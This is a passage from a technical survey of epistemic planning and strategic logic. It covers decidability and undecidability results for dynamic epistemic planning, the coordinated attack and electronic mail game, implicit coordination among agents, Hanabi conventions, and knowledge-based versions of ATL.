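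Only finitely many states differ in this sense. With m facts, there are 2^m combinations of facts that can be true at a world. At depth 1, each agent may consider any set of these combinations possible, which adds an exponential, and each further level adds another. The total is a tower of n + 1 exponentials, which matches the bound in the table. In the attack problem, long enough chains are indistinguishable at any fixed depth, so a search for a goal that doesn't mention common knowledge can stop.

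The argument fails if a precondition contains a knowledge operator. Each step back through an action can then add a level of depth. Whether a plan of 50 actions reaches a goal of depth 1 may depend on the initial state down to depth 51, and no single depth is enough for plans of every length.

Another proof of decidability uses finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory that read a string one symbol at a time. Aucher, Maubert and Pinchinat took this approach in 2014, and they are among several groups that Maubert and colleagues credit with the decidability result. Every world that a plan can produce corresponds to a string of an initial world and the events that followed, such as "w1, arrives, captured". One automaton reads such a string and keeps track of the current facts, which is all it needs to check that each event was possible. For each agent, another automaton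 reads two strings side by side and checks that the agent could not distinguish the two initial worlds or any pair of corresponding events.

These few automata describe the infinite collection of all reachable worlds and the relations between them, which logicians call an automatic structure. Standard constructions combine the automata into a single one that accepts exactly the strings at which the goal is true, and an algorithm can check whether any of these strings comes from a plan. Handling a knowledge operator can make the automaton exponentially larger, so goals with deeply nested knowledge operators still take a lot of computation. The method also extends to controllers that must respond to an opponent. It fails when events have epistemic preconditions, because whether an event is possible at one world then depends on which other worlds remain, and the current facts do not determine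 that.

The problem becomes easier if propositional actions also leave all facts unchanged. An event that is possible at a world then stays possible there, so only the number of times each action occurs matters, not the order. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber found that plan existence is PSPACE-complete when the links between events form trees and NP-complete when they form chains, which include single events. They also proved that checking a given plan is PSPACE-hard, which is plausible because the model can double in size with every action.

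### A proof for preconditions of depth 1

Aucher and Bolander showed in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013) that plan existence is undecidable even if actions change only what agents know. A 2016 result showed that it remains undecidable when preconditions are limited to modal depth 2. The problem was known to be decidable at depth 0, but Bolander still listed depth 1 as open in lecture slides from 2023. Achilleos proved in April 2026 that this case is also undecidable.

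The proof uses a puzzle that Emil Post published in 1946, known as Post's correspondence problem. The puzzle supplies a finite set of blocks, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below. A player may use each block as often as desired and tries to line up blocks so that the top row and the bottom row spell the same string. For example, take these three blocks:

| Block | Top | Bottom |
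|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 011 | 11 |

The sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 is a match, because both rows spell 101110011. No algorithm can decide for every set of blocks whether a match exists. Achilleos shows how to turn any set of blocks into a planning task that has a solution exactly when the blocks have a match. An algorithm for plan existence would therefore also decide Post's problem.

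The simplest version has one agent and places no conditions on the agent's relation, so arrows can be one-way. Two paths start from a common root, one for each row. Each world on a path carries one symbol and has an arrow to the world with the next symbol. Beyond the end of each path is a supply of two worlds, one marked 0 and one marked 1, each with arrows to itself and to the other.

In the first stage, the plan builds the rows. Each block has one action, whose event model contains an event for each symbol in the block. Each of these events has a precondition that is true at the supply world with that symbol, so the update places a copy of that world at the end of the path. Another event preserves the supply. This works because one supply world can satisfy the preconditions of several events, and product update makes a copy for each.

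| Action | Top path | Bottom path |
|---|---|---|
| add block 1 | 1 | 101 |
| add block 3 | 1011 | 10111 |
| add block 2 | 101110 | 1011100 |
| add block 3 | 101110011 | 101110011 |

A single action then starts the second stage by deleting the supplies and a marker world that had been accessible from the root. Without that marker, no block can be added. Nothing can bring the marker back, because the agent at the root now knows that it is not in a marker world, and agents keep their knowledge of basic facts if actions change no facts.

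In the second stage, the plan compares the rows from the end backwards, using the actions "remove 0" and "remove 1". A formula of depth 1 can identify the last world on a path, because no further symbol is accessible from it. "Remove 1" deletes the last world of each path if it carries a 1. If a path ends in 0 or has no symbols left, its last world stays but permanently loses its arrow to another marker, one that means "no mistake so far". The goal is for both paths to be empty and still have their markers.

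For the match 1, 3, 2, 3, the plan takes 14 actions: it adds four blocks, changes stage, and removes the symbols 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. If the plan had stopped adding blocks after 1 and 3, the paths would be 1011 and 10111. Removing two symbols from each would leave 10 and 101, which end in different symbols, so removing either symbol next would leave a permanent mistake.

Every precondition concerns only a world and its immediate successors. Changes of fact could have been used to step through the states of a simulated machine, and deeper preconditions could have been used to check worlds further away. Achilleos avoids both by working only at the ends of the paths.

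In S5 every arrow also runs backwards, so a path no longer has a direction. Achilleos restores the direction by using two agents whose links alternate along the path, with a separator after each symbol. The plan for the example then has 23 actions, because it must also remove nine separators. This version shows that the problem is undecidable for two or more agents, whether their relations describe knowledge, belief or neither.

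### When there is only one agent

For a single agent, the complexity of deciding whether a plan exists depends on negative introspection, the principle that if an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know it. Achilleos shows that with negative introspection, as in S5 and KD45, the problem is NP-complete when preconditions have depth 1 and actions do not change facts. In S5, for example, all worlds accessible from the actual one are accessible from each other, so those that agree on every fact can be merged. An action can then only delete worlds, so a plan never needs more steps than there are worlds.

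The problem is still NP-hard because a planner may have to choose which worlds to delete. To encode whether a propositional formula can be true, Achilleos gives each variable its own world and an action that deletes that world. The goal is the formula with each variable replaced by the statement that the agent considers that variable's world possible.

Without negative introspection, the problem can be undecidable even for one agent. This holds when the accessibility relation is unrestricted, reflexive and symmetric, or reflexive and transitive (the logic S4). Aucher and Bolander had already proved the S4 case, but with deeper preconditions. These cases matter less for planning than the two-agent result, because planning models normally use S5 or KD45, and Achilleos concedes that the unrestricted case is probably not very realistic.

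The single-agent S5 problem remains decidable when actions can change facts. Bolander and Andersen's argument applies here too, because the number of different states is still finite. But the NP bound no longer holds in general, because the problem then includes classical planning as a special case.

### Restricting knowledge and observation

Achilleos suggests that modal depth may be the wrong measure of difficulty, since other restrictions allow preconditions about knowledge and still keep the problem decidable. One requires actions to be separable, meaning that no two events in an action can both be possible at the same world. Each world then has at most one successor, so the model cannot grow. The open peek is separable because one of its events requires heads and the other requires tails. Sending the messenger is not separable, because "arrives" and "captured" are both possible at the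 same world. Achilleos's proof also depends on non-separable actions, because the supply worlds could not produce copies without them.

Burigana and colleagues restrict the agents' knowledge instead. They add to S5 an axiom called commutativity:

K_a K_b φ → K_b K_a φ, for all agents a and b and every formula φ.

If a knows that b knows something, then b knows that a knows it. With two agents, this principle makes K_a K_b φ amount to common knowledge of φ. Suppose that a knows that b knows φ. By introspection, a also knows that b knows that b knows φ. Swapping the first two operators then shows that b knows that a knows that b knows φ, and the same steps produce any longer chain. With more agents, one knowledge operator for each is enough. Any reachable world can then be reached in at most as many steps as there are agents. The number of agents and facts therefore limits the size of the model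 after merging, so a search must end.

Burigana and colleagues consider the axiom reasonable for cooperative teams whose members can observe one another. The model after the open peek satisfies it, but the attack problem violates it after one delivery, when b knows that a knows d but a does not know that b knows d. Product update can thus turn a state that satisfies the axiom into one that does not. Burigana and colleagues therefore reject every plan that passes through a state that violates the axiom. In the attack problem, the search then stops immediately and correctly reports that common knowledge cannot be achieved.

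The rule is too strict for other goals. If the goal were only that b know d, a single delivered message would achieve it, but the rule excludes this plan too. The restriction changes which tasks have solutions, so when a planner that uses it finds no plan, that result is reliable only if the situation satisfies the axiom. Burigana and colleagues leave open how best to repair the states that violate the axiom, but note that their decidability results would still hold after such repairs.

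One weaker version of the axiom allows reordering only in longer chains, for example from K_a K_b K_a K_b φ to K_b K_a K_b K_a φ. Under this version, plan existence remains decidable for two agents but becomes undecidable for three or more. Another version allows reordering only in chains that contain a fixed number of different agents, each once, and keeps the problem decidable for any number of agents.

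The axiom also covers some practical systems that restrict who observes what. In the action language mA*, each agent either observes an action fully, knows only that it is happening, or is unaware of it. Burigana and colleagues prove that plan existence is decidable for the part of mA* in which no agent is unaware of any action and every factual change is public. They prove the same for a planning system by Kominis and Geffner. The secret peek falls outside this part of mA* because b is unaware of it.

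### What undecidability means for a planner

Even though the planning problem is undecidable, breadth-first search will eventually find any plan that exists, given enough time and memory. But there is no general way to tell when to stop searching because no plan exists. If a formula could compute a limit on the length of a task's shortest plan from the task's size, searching up to that limit would decide the problem, so no such formula exists. A planner that searches up to 100 steps without finding a plan has shown only that there is no plan of 100 steps or fewer.

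A planner can also limit how deeply it represents knowledge. In his 2023 slides, Bolander describes a search with a depth limit k. Every plan it returns is correct, and if the task has a solution of length at most u, the search finds one whenever

k ≥ c·u + o,

where c is the greatest modal depth of any precondition and o is the depth of the goal. In the coin task, the announcement has a precondition of depth 1, the plan has two actions, and the goal has depth 1, so k = 3 is enough. For propositional actions c is 0, and a limit equal to the depth of the goal is enough for plans of any length. This is the same fact that makes propositional planning decidable.

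The guaranteed running time is a tower of k + 1 exponentials in the number of agents or facts, whichever is larger. Bolander also reports, from work with Lequen, that even checking a given plan can be intractable unless five quantities are all small: the number of agents, the number of facts, the depth of the goal, the depth of the preconditions and the length of the plan.

A decidable problem can therefore still take too long to solve in practice. With propositional actions and a goal of depth 2, the general time bound is already three nested exponentials.

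## Joint action without a central planner

In the plans so far, a single planner chose every action. When agents choose separately, each has to rely on the others to do their part. How much they must know about one another depends largely on whether they have to act at the same time or can take turns.

### The coordinated attack

The two armies problem from the previous section is the standard example of acting at the same moment. The generals win if both attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They have agreed on nothing in advance. Halpern and Moses prove that generals who insist on certainty never attack, even on a night when every message arrives. The proof has four premises:

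- Each general follows a fixed rule, and his actions depend only on his own observations and his clock.
- Whenever one general attacks, the other attacks at the same moment.
- If no message arrives, neither general attacks.
- A general who receives nothing for a while cannot rule out that the other has received nothing either.

The first half of the proof shows that an attack requires common knowledge. Suppose both generals attack. In every situation A cannot tell apart from the actual one, A follows the same rule and attacks, so by the second premise B attacks too. A therefore knows that both are attacking, and by the same reasoning so does B. This holds in every situation where they attack, including those a general merely considers possible, so each also knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

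The second half shows that unreliable messages never create this common knowledge. Suppose B received the last message to arrive before the attack. A has received nothing since, so A cannot rule out that the message was lost. If the attack is common knowledge, A knows that it is, so it must also be common knowledge if that message never arrived. Repeating this step removes every earlier message in turn. The attack would then be common knowledge even if no message had arrived, which is impossible because there is no attack in that case.

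The growing chain of worlds in the previous section is the DEL version of the result that no plan makes a's decision common knowledge. *Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2019) adds that a plan with n messages can achieve n levels of "everyone knows that a will attack". The generals can therefore reach any finite depth of knowledge and still be unable to attack.

### Weakening the premises

Halpern and Moses show that the argument also works if every message arrives but may take arbitrarily long. Even a small, bounded uncertainty about delivery time can prevent common knowledge. Suppose a message arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and both sides know this. The sender has to wait ε seconds to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver does not know which delay occurred, and so has to wait a further ε seconds to be sure that the sender is sure. Each additional level of "the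 sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, so the two sides never reach common knowledge that the message was delivered.

A shared clock removes the difficulty. If the message states when it was sent, the fact that it was sent becomes common knowledge ε seconds after that time, so both sides can gain common knowledge at the same instant. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, agents in practical systems never gain common knowledge of new facts, because timing in those systems is always slightly uncertain. Most tasks require only a weaker condition. If a broadcast reaches everyone within ε seconds, it produces what they call ε-common knowledge, which is enough for actions that must happen within ε seconds of each other.

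When messages can get lost, no protocol can guarantee even the weaker goal that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. But a protocol can make this highly probable. For example, A could decide to attack and send three messengers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of capture, and B could attack if at least one arrives. B would fail to join only one time in a thousand. This protocol gives up the second premise, since A attacks without knowing that B will.

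### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, asks what happens when players weigh gains against losses instead of demanding certainty. Two players each choose A or B, and chance determines whether they are playing game a, which is more likely, or game b. If both choose the action that matches the game, each gains, say, 1. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 2. All other payoffs are 0. Only player 1 learns which game it is. In game b, player 1's computer automatically sends a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has the same small chance of getting lost.

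In game a, player 1 chooses A, because B can never do better there. Player 2, on receiving no message, thinks game a more likely and also chooses A. If player 1 knows that it is game b but has received no confirmation, either the first message or the confirmation got lost. It is slightly more likely that the first message did, because the confirmation could get lost only if the first message had arrived. Player 2 has therefore probably received nothing and will choose A, so player 1 should not risk B. The same reasoning applies to a player whose second, third or hundredth message has gone unanswered. Both players choose A however many messages arrive, although with common knowledge of game b they could both choose B and do better.

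The generals in the three-messenger example succeed because they keep to their rule, whereas Rubinstein's players reconsider whenever a confirmation fails to arrive. The confirmations create the doubt that prevents coordination. If the system allowed only one message and no confirmation, player 1 would expect the message to arrive and could choose B, and player 2 could choose B on receiving it.

According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players, and may hold when players choose whether to communicate. But the conclusion relies on common knowledge that both players are rational, and without that assumption they may be able to coordinate.

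### Taking another agent's perspective

In many joint tasks, agents need not act at the same time; one can do its part and leave another to continue. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) defines when an agent can rely on this without an agreed joint plan.

In their example, Bob wants to borrow Anne's apartment while she is away. She has put the key under the door mat, but he does not know this. The model has two worlds, one with the key under the mat (the actual world) and one without. Anne can tell these worlds apart, but Bob cannot. The goal is for Bob to have the key, and his only action is to try to take it from under the mat. This action is a solution under the previous section's definition of an epistemic plan, and Anne knows that it would work. But Bob does not know it, so she cannot expect him to try.

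A perspective shift makes this precise. For a state s and an agent i, let s^i be s from i's perspective. Its designated worlds are all the worlds that i cannot tell apart from some designated world of s. A formula φ is true in s^i exactly when K_i φ is true in s. From Anne's perspective, only the world with the key is designated. When she shifts to Bob's perspective, both worlds are designated, and in one of them his attempt fails.

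Each action has one owner, the agent who performs it. If agent i1 owns action a1, agent i2 owns a2, and so on, the plan a1, …, an is implicitly coordinated if this formula is true in the initial state:

K_i1 ((a1)) K_i2 ((a2)) … K_in ((an)) goal

Here ((a)) φ means that action a is possible and φ will be true after it. When its turn comes, each agent must know that its action is possible and that the rest of the plan will succeed in the same sense.

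Now suppose Anne can also phone Bob and tell him where the key is. The plan "Anne tells Bob, Bob takes the key" passes the test:

1. From Anne's perspective, the key is under the mat, so she can truthfully say so.
2. Her announcement deletes the world without the key.
3. From Bob's perspective, only the world with the key now remains, so he knows that he will succeed.

Anne does not have to tell Bob to take the key. She phones because she foresees that he will then know how to continue.

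The formula has one knowledge operator for each action, plus any in the goal. Agents who take turns therefore need only a finite depth of knowledge, unless the goal requires more.

A fixed sequence of actions is not always enough. In another example, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can hand it only to agent 2, and only the agent holding the letter can read the address. Agent 1 can plan both steps. Agent 2 cannot, because the letter might be for agent 2, but it can form a policy of keeping the letter if it is the addressee and passing it on otherwise. An implicitly coordinated policy has to work in every state that the next agent to act considers possible, even if an outside observer could rule some of them out. So there may be no such policy even when a central planner could find a policy that works.

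### Tests on cards and letters

Engesser and colleagues built a planner for these plans and policies and tested it on two problems. In one, the Russian card problem, Alice and Bob each hold three of seven cards, numbered 0 to 6, and Eve holds the last. Using only public announcements, Alice and Bob must tell each other their hands without revealing to Eve who holds any card but her own.

The initial model has 140 worlds, one for each deal. To keep the search manageable, Engesser and colleagues fixed Alice's hand as 012 and required her to announce five possible hands, including the true one. Bob then had to announce Eve's card. That left 46,376 options for Alice and seven for Bob. The planner took about two hours and 600 MB of memory to find a solution, in which Alice says that her hand is one of 012, 034, 156, 236 and 245.

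Suppose Eve holds 6, so that Bob holds 3, 4 and 5. Every hand on the list except 012 contains one of Bob's cards, so he knows the whole deal. Eve can rule out only 156 and 236. Each of the other six cards is in some but not all of the three remaining hands, so she cannot tell who holds any of them. The planner found this solution from Alice's own perspective, but only after its designers had specified the form of both announcements.

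The second problem extends the letter example to random networks of agents, with 100 trials for each setting. In one version, the agent passing the letter lets the receiver see the address. As the network grew from 10 agents to 50, the average distance to the addressee rose from 1.4 steps to 3.6, and planning time rose from 0.02 seconds to 5.02. In the other version, an agent can check only whether the letter is for itself, so a policy may have to send the letter past everyone. Planning time rose from 0.02 seconds for 10 agents to 38.76 seconds for 30.

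The time grows exponentially with the length of the plan, but the models never have more than one world for each possible addressee, because the actions are separable in the sense of the previous section. These tests therefore avoid the growth in model size that makes epistemic planning hard in general.

### When separate plans clash

Each agent may have a policy that would succeed if all followed it, but the agents may choose different policies. *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem and calls agents lazy if they prefer policies in which someone else acts. When two lazy agents could each reach the goal in one step, each waits for the other and neither acts.

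Eager agents prefer to act themselves, which prevents such deadlocks but can make execution go on forever. For example, a chess piece stands in the middle of a row of five cells. Agent 1 can move it only left, agent 2 can move it only right, and the goal is to reach either end. If both agents are eager and they alternate, the piece moves back and forth forever.

"Optimally eager" agents choose a policy with the lowest worst-case number of steps, and act themselves if several are equally good. After agent 1 has moved the piece left, agent 2 sees that the left end is now nearer and stops resisting. But agents with different information may count the steps differently. Suppose agent 1 thinks the piece may start in cell 3 or 4, and agent 2 thinks cell 2 or 3. Agent 1 calculates that going right takes at most two steps and going left three, and agent 2 calculates the opposite. Each wants the other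 to act, so they are deadlocked again. Bolander and colleagues therefore measure each step from the perspective of the agent who has to take it. Both directions then take at most three steps, so both agents are willing to start.

With this measure, optimally eager agents never deadlock if their policies cover every solvable situation that other agents' moves might lead to. If all agents also have the same information throughout, they always reach the goal.

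There is no such guarantee when their information differs. Suppose both ends are targets, but agent 1 knows only about the left one and agent 2 only about the right one. Each has just one policy that it knows will succeed, which is to keep moving the piece its own way. They may therefore undo each other's moves forever, whatever type of agent they are. (As printed, the 2018 goal formula would require the piece to be at both ends at once. Bolander (2024), in *Implicit coordination for epistemic planning and human-robot collaboration*, gives the intended goal, which is to reach either target.)

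### Path finding with unknown destinations

*Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty* (Nebel, Bolander and colleagues, 2019) gives stronger guarantees for a narrower problem. Agents move one at a time along the edges of a graph, and no two can occupy the same place. Each agent has to reach its own destination, and the agents cannot discuss their plans.

If everyone knows all the destinations, optimally eager agents always succeed, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. "Conservative" eager agents avoid this computation. When another agent makes an unexpected move, they plan again from the original starting position and keep the moves already made as the start of the new plan. No plan may visit the same configuration twice, so the agents cannot loop. However, execution can take exponentially longer than a single agent's plan.

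Suppose each agent knows its own destination but only a list of possible destinations for the others. An agent that has reached its destination must announce this and then stay there. The agents plan around "stepping stones", configurations where one agent can reach any of its possible destinations and the others can still finish afterwards. In a four-cell example that Bolander and colleagues describe, two robots need seven moves instead of five because they do not know each other's destinations.

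Optimally eager agents can now keep acting forever, while conservative eager agents still succeed, though perhaps after exponentially many moves. Nebel and colleagues combine the two approaches to address these problems. They also show that deciding whether a plan of at most a given length exists is PSPACE-complete, although for a fixed number of agents it takes polynomial time in the size of the graph. They conclude that communicating before execution starts is well worthwhile.

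### Learning from another agent's choices

The agents in these studies learn from what an action reveals directly, but not from the fact that another agent chose it. In the chess example, agent 2 could infer from agent 1's first move that there is a target on the left. Game theorists call this kind of reasoning forward induction.

Nebel's *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty* describes a problem that agents can solve only in this way. A square agent could go straight to one of its two possible destinations, but instead moves aside to let a circle agent pass. The circle agent concludes that the square agent must be going to the other destination, and can move without risk of blocking it.

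The inference is valid only if the square agent always chooses shortest plans, and it helps only if the circle agent draws it. Nebel points out that all agents therefore have to reason at the same level. An agent may also have no way to signal except by staying put, which the others cannot distinguish from slowness. Nebel suggests adding a visible "wait" action.

### Knowledge and convention in Hanabi

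In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build a pile in each of five colours, from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one number. The supply of hints is limited, and the third wrongly played card ends the game.

Suppose the red pile has reached 1, and Dan points out the only red card in Carol's hand. From the rules, she knows only that this card is red and the others are not. If Dan also tells her that it is a 2, she knows that it is the red 2 and that she can play it. This inference is valid whoever Dan is and whatever he intended.

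Many players avoid needing the second hint by adopting a convention that pointing out a single card means "play it". Carol then concludes from the first hint alone that she has the red 2. In DEL terms, the convention strengthens the precondition of Dan's hint from "this is her only red card" to "this is her only red card, and she can play it". If Dan does not share the convention and only wanted to stop her from discarding the red 5, she has used the wrong event model and will play the wrong card.

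Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves develop such conventions, which often fail with other partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that agents trained this way scored about 24 points with themselves but only about 2.5 with agents from separate runs of the same training method. Other-play discourages arbitrary conventions, for example by shuffling the colour labels between partners during training. Its best version scored about 22 with separately trained partners. With human partners, an other-play agent averaged about 16, compared with about 9 for an agent trained only with copies of itself.

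*Off-Belief Learning* (2021), also by Hu and colleagues, separates the two kinds of inference more directly. During training, each agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it can learn from a hint's content but not from the partner's choice to give it. These agents scored about 21, both with themselves and with separately trained partners. Repeating the procedure, with each new agent interpreting moves as if the previous agent had made them, raised both scores to about 24. Separate training runs arrived at compatible conventions because they started from the same convention-free play.

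Human players have their own conventions. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević et al., 2025) tested agents with simulated human players trained on records of human games. In the two-player game, an off-belief agent trained without human games did better than methods that used a small number of them.

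## Strategies an agent can follow with what it knows

The players in Hanabi all want the same result, but an agent with opponents needs a strategy that works whatever its opponents do. Logicians often express the claim that an agent has such a strategy in Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997. ATL assumes that every agent sees the whole situation. When agents see only part of it, the statement "a can win" has several meanings, which a small guessing game illustrates.

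Someone tosses the coin and covers it with the cup before agent a can see it. Agent a then names a side and wins if it is right.

```
start --toss--> w1 (heads)     say heads: win      say tails: lose
      --toss--> w2 (tails)     say heads: lose     say tails: win

a cannot tell w1 from w2
```

### Strategies and outcomes

A game model for ATL consists of states, the facts true at each state, the actions available to each agent there, and a transition function, which gives the next state for every combination of actions, one per agent. Here the toss is the action of an extra agent, the environment. For imperfect information, the model also has a relation ~a for each agent a, where q ~a q′ means that a cannot tell state q from state q′.

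A strategy for a is a function from states to actions, and a strategy for a group A consists of one strategy for each member. If A follows strategy S from state q while everyone else does anything the rules allow, the game can take various infinite paths. The set of these paths is the outcome of S from q, written out(q, S). ATL's coalition operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ then has this truth clause:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F φ is true at q if and only if A has a strategy S such that every path in out(q, S) has a point where φ is true.

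F means "now or at some later time", X means "at the next state", G means "always", and φ U ψ means "φ until ψ". So ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F win means that a can make sure of winning.

These strategies are memoryless, whereas Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman let a strategy depend on the whole history of the game. Jamroga and Ågotnes point out in *Constructive Knowledge* that the choice between the two matters when information is imperfect, though not for basic ATL with perfect information.

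### Three readings of "a can win"

By the clause above, agent a can win from the start, because the strategy "say heads at w1 and tails at w2" succeeds however the coin lands. But agent a cannot follow this strategy, because it does not know whether it is in w1 or w2.

The usual remedy is to allow only uniform strategies. In symbols, a strategy s for agent a is uniform if

q ~a q′ implies s(q) = s(q′).

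The condition makes sense only if agent a has the same actions available at q and q′. Otherwise a could tell the two states apart by checking what it can do. For agents with perfect recall, the same condition applies to histories instead of states.

In the guessing game, a uniform strategy gives the same answer at w1 and w2. An agent has the objective ability to win if some uniform strategy succeeds from the actual state. If the coin has landed heads, the actual state is w1 and "say heads" wins, so agent a has this ability. But a has no reason to choose "say heads" over "say tails". Subjective ability requires one uniform strategy that succeeds from every state a considers possible. Agent a lacks this ability because "say heads" fails from w2 and "say tails" fails from w1.

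Suppose that b has peeked and announces, "It is heads." The announcement deletes w2, and "say heads" wins from the only state that a still considers possible. Agent a has gained the subjective ability to win, although its actions haven't changed. If the coin had landed tails, b could have announced that instead, so b can give agent a this ability either way.

After the announcement, the objective and subjective readings agree. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) notes that the two readings always agree when the group considers only the actual state possible, provided the goal contains no further claims about ability.

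The subjective operator can express knowledge. According to *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022), "agent a knows φ" is equivalent to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ (φ U φ) on the subjective reading. The goal "φ until φ" is achieved exactly when φ is true now, whatever anyone does next, so the formula means that φ is true at every state agent a considers possible. On the objective reading, it means only that φ is true.

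### The flaw in the first epistemic version of ATL

In 2002 van der Hoek and Wooldridge added knowledge operators to ATL. Their logic, Alternating-time Temporal Epistemic Logic (ATEL), describes what agents know, but it still counts every function from states to actions as a strategy. In the guessing game, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F win is therefore true in ATEL before the toss. Putting a knowledge operator in front of the formula does not help, because K_a ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F win is also true then.

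*Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Jamroga 2003) illustrates the problem with a card game. The deck has an ace, a king and a queen. The ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the queen beats the ace. Two players receive one card each, and the first player may keep this card or trade it for the one left in the deck. If the first player has the ace, keeping it wins against the king and trading it wins against the queen. Every deal has exactly one winning choice, but that choice depends on the opponent's card, which the first player cannot see. According to ATEL, the first player can nevertheless guarantee a win, and knows this.

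Jamroga proposed requiring uniform strategies. The original ATEL models could not express this requirement, because they identified each action with the set of states it might lead to. Trading an ace leads to different states depending on the deal, so the models treated it as a different action for each deal. Jamroga therefore named the actions. With named actions and uniform strategies, the first player can no longer be sure of winning alone, but can still win in a coalition with the environment, which deals the cards.

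In a corrected version of the paper, Jamroga warned that this solution was not final. The guessing game shows why. Before the toss, a has no uniform strategy that wins however the coin lands. After the toss it has one, on the objective reading, whichever side is up. So a acquires an ability merely by waiting, without having learned anything. This also breaks a basic law of ATL:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F φ is true exactly when φ is already true or ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ X ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F φ is true.

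Before the toss, with φ = win, the right-hand side is true and the left-hand side is false. On the subjective reading, agent a cannot guarantee a win either before or after the toss, so the oddity does not arise in this game.

### Knowing that some strategy wins and knowing which one

After the toss, a knows that one of its two answers will win. It does not know of either answer that it will win. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. The two differ in the order of "knows" and "there is":

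- *de dicto*: a knows that there is a uniform strategy that wins.
- *de re*: there is a uniform strategy that a knows to win.

Knowing that some winning strategy exists is different from knowing that a particular strategy wins, and only the second gives an agent something to act on. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) expresses both kinds of knowledge in a logic that can quantify over moves. In its example, after any move by player A, player B knows that some reply wins but does not know of any particular reply that it wins.

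Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, each of which implies the ones above it in the table. The third column is for a version of the game with an added state, in which the cup is empty and every answer loses. Agent a cannot tell this state from the other two.

| | Before the toss | Heads, a uninformed | Heads, but for all a knows the cup is empty | Heads, after b's announcement |
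|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some function from states to actions wins | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Some uniform strategy wins | no | yes | yes | yes |
| a knows that some uniform strategy wins | no | yes | no | yes |
| a knows of a uniform strategy that it wins | no | no | no | yes |

ATEL can express only the first level. Jamroga's repair adds the second and third, and several later logics express the fourth. Pierre-Yves Schobbens introduced the simplest of these in 2004. He treated information and recall as independent choices, which gave four versions of ATL. In ATL_ir, the version for imperfect information and memoryless strategies, the coalition operator extends subjective ability to groups by requiring one uniform strategy that succeeds from every state that any member considers possible.

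Jamroga and Ågotnes wanted to express all these levels by combining one ability operator with operators for knowledge. The standard knowledge operator K_a is not enough, because K_a ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ X win can be true even if a needs a different strategy to win at each state it considers possible. They therefore evaluate formulas at sets of states. In their Constructive Strategic Logic, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ X win is true at a set Q if one uniform strategy wins from every state in Q. A second knowledge operator, for "constructive" knowledge, evaluates the rest of the formula at the set of all states that a considers possible.

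At w1 after the toss, the standard operator requires that a can win from each of w1 and w2, which is true. The constructive operator requires that a can win from the set {w1, w2}, which is false. The name "constructive" refers to constructivism in mathematics, which holds that proving an object exists requires producing it.

### Whose knowledge counts for a coalition

A single agent has to know its own strategy, but for a team it may be enough that one member knows the strategy, or every member may have to know it, or it may have to be common knowledge. Maubert and colleagues define a distributed strategy as a choice of one uniform strategy for each team member. It wins if every play that follows it eventually reaches the goal. This definition doesn't require that any member be able to identify the winning strategy.

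Suppose the coin shows heads, b has peeked and a is about to answer. The team of a and b has a winning strategy, in which a says heads, but only b can identify it. They have distributed knowledge of the strategy, since they would find it by pooling their information. Because they do not both know it, however, the claim that the team can win at the next step is false in ATL_ir, even though the team could win if b first told a what the coin shows.

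In 2004 Jamroga and van der Hoek proposed a logic whose ability operator specifies who acts, who must identify the strategy, and in what sense they must know it. The people who identify the strategy need not be the ones who carry it out. Jamroga and Ågotnes give the example of a company that cannot tell whether the market is bad, good for small firms, or dominated by a few large ones. One consultant can recognise only the market dominated by large firms, and another only the bad market. When the market is good for small firms, neither consultant alone can identify the right strategy, but together they can rule out the other two cases. In a bad market, they can advise the company to wait and then consult them again.

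Another of their examples shows the difference between "everyone knows" and common knowledge. Two robots, a and b, each hold one card from a deck of ace, king and queen, and each sees only its own card. They win as a team if a ends up with the better card. The ace is normally best and the queen worst. Robot a may exchange its card for the remaining one, and at the same moment b may change the rules so that the queen beats the ace, with the other comparisons unchanged.

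Suppose robot a holds the ace and robot b holds the queen. If a keeps its card and b does not change the rules, they win. Robot a considers it possible that b holds the king, and b considers it possible that a holds the king, but the same plan wins in those cases too, so each robot knows that the plan works.

The robots do not have common knowledge of any winning plan. Robot b thinks that a may hold the king, and in that case a would think that b may hold the ace. Repeating this reasoning reaches all six possible deals, so a commonly known winning plan would have to win in all of them. No uniform plan does, because if a holds the queen, it has to exchange it when b has the king but keep it when b has the ace.

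The kind of group knowledge a team needs depends on how its members communicate. Jamroga and Ågotnes suggest that robbers who can talk beforehand need only distributed knowledge of a strategy. If they have to coordinate without talking, each also has to expect the others to pick the same strategy, which requires something close to common knowledge.

### Knowing how as a single operator

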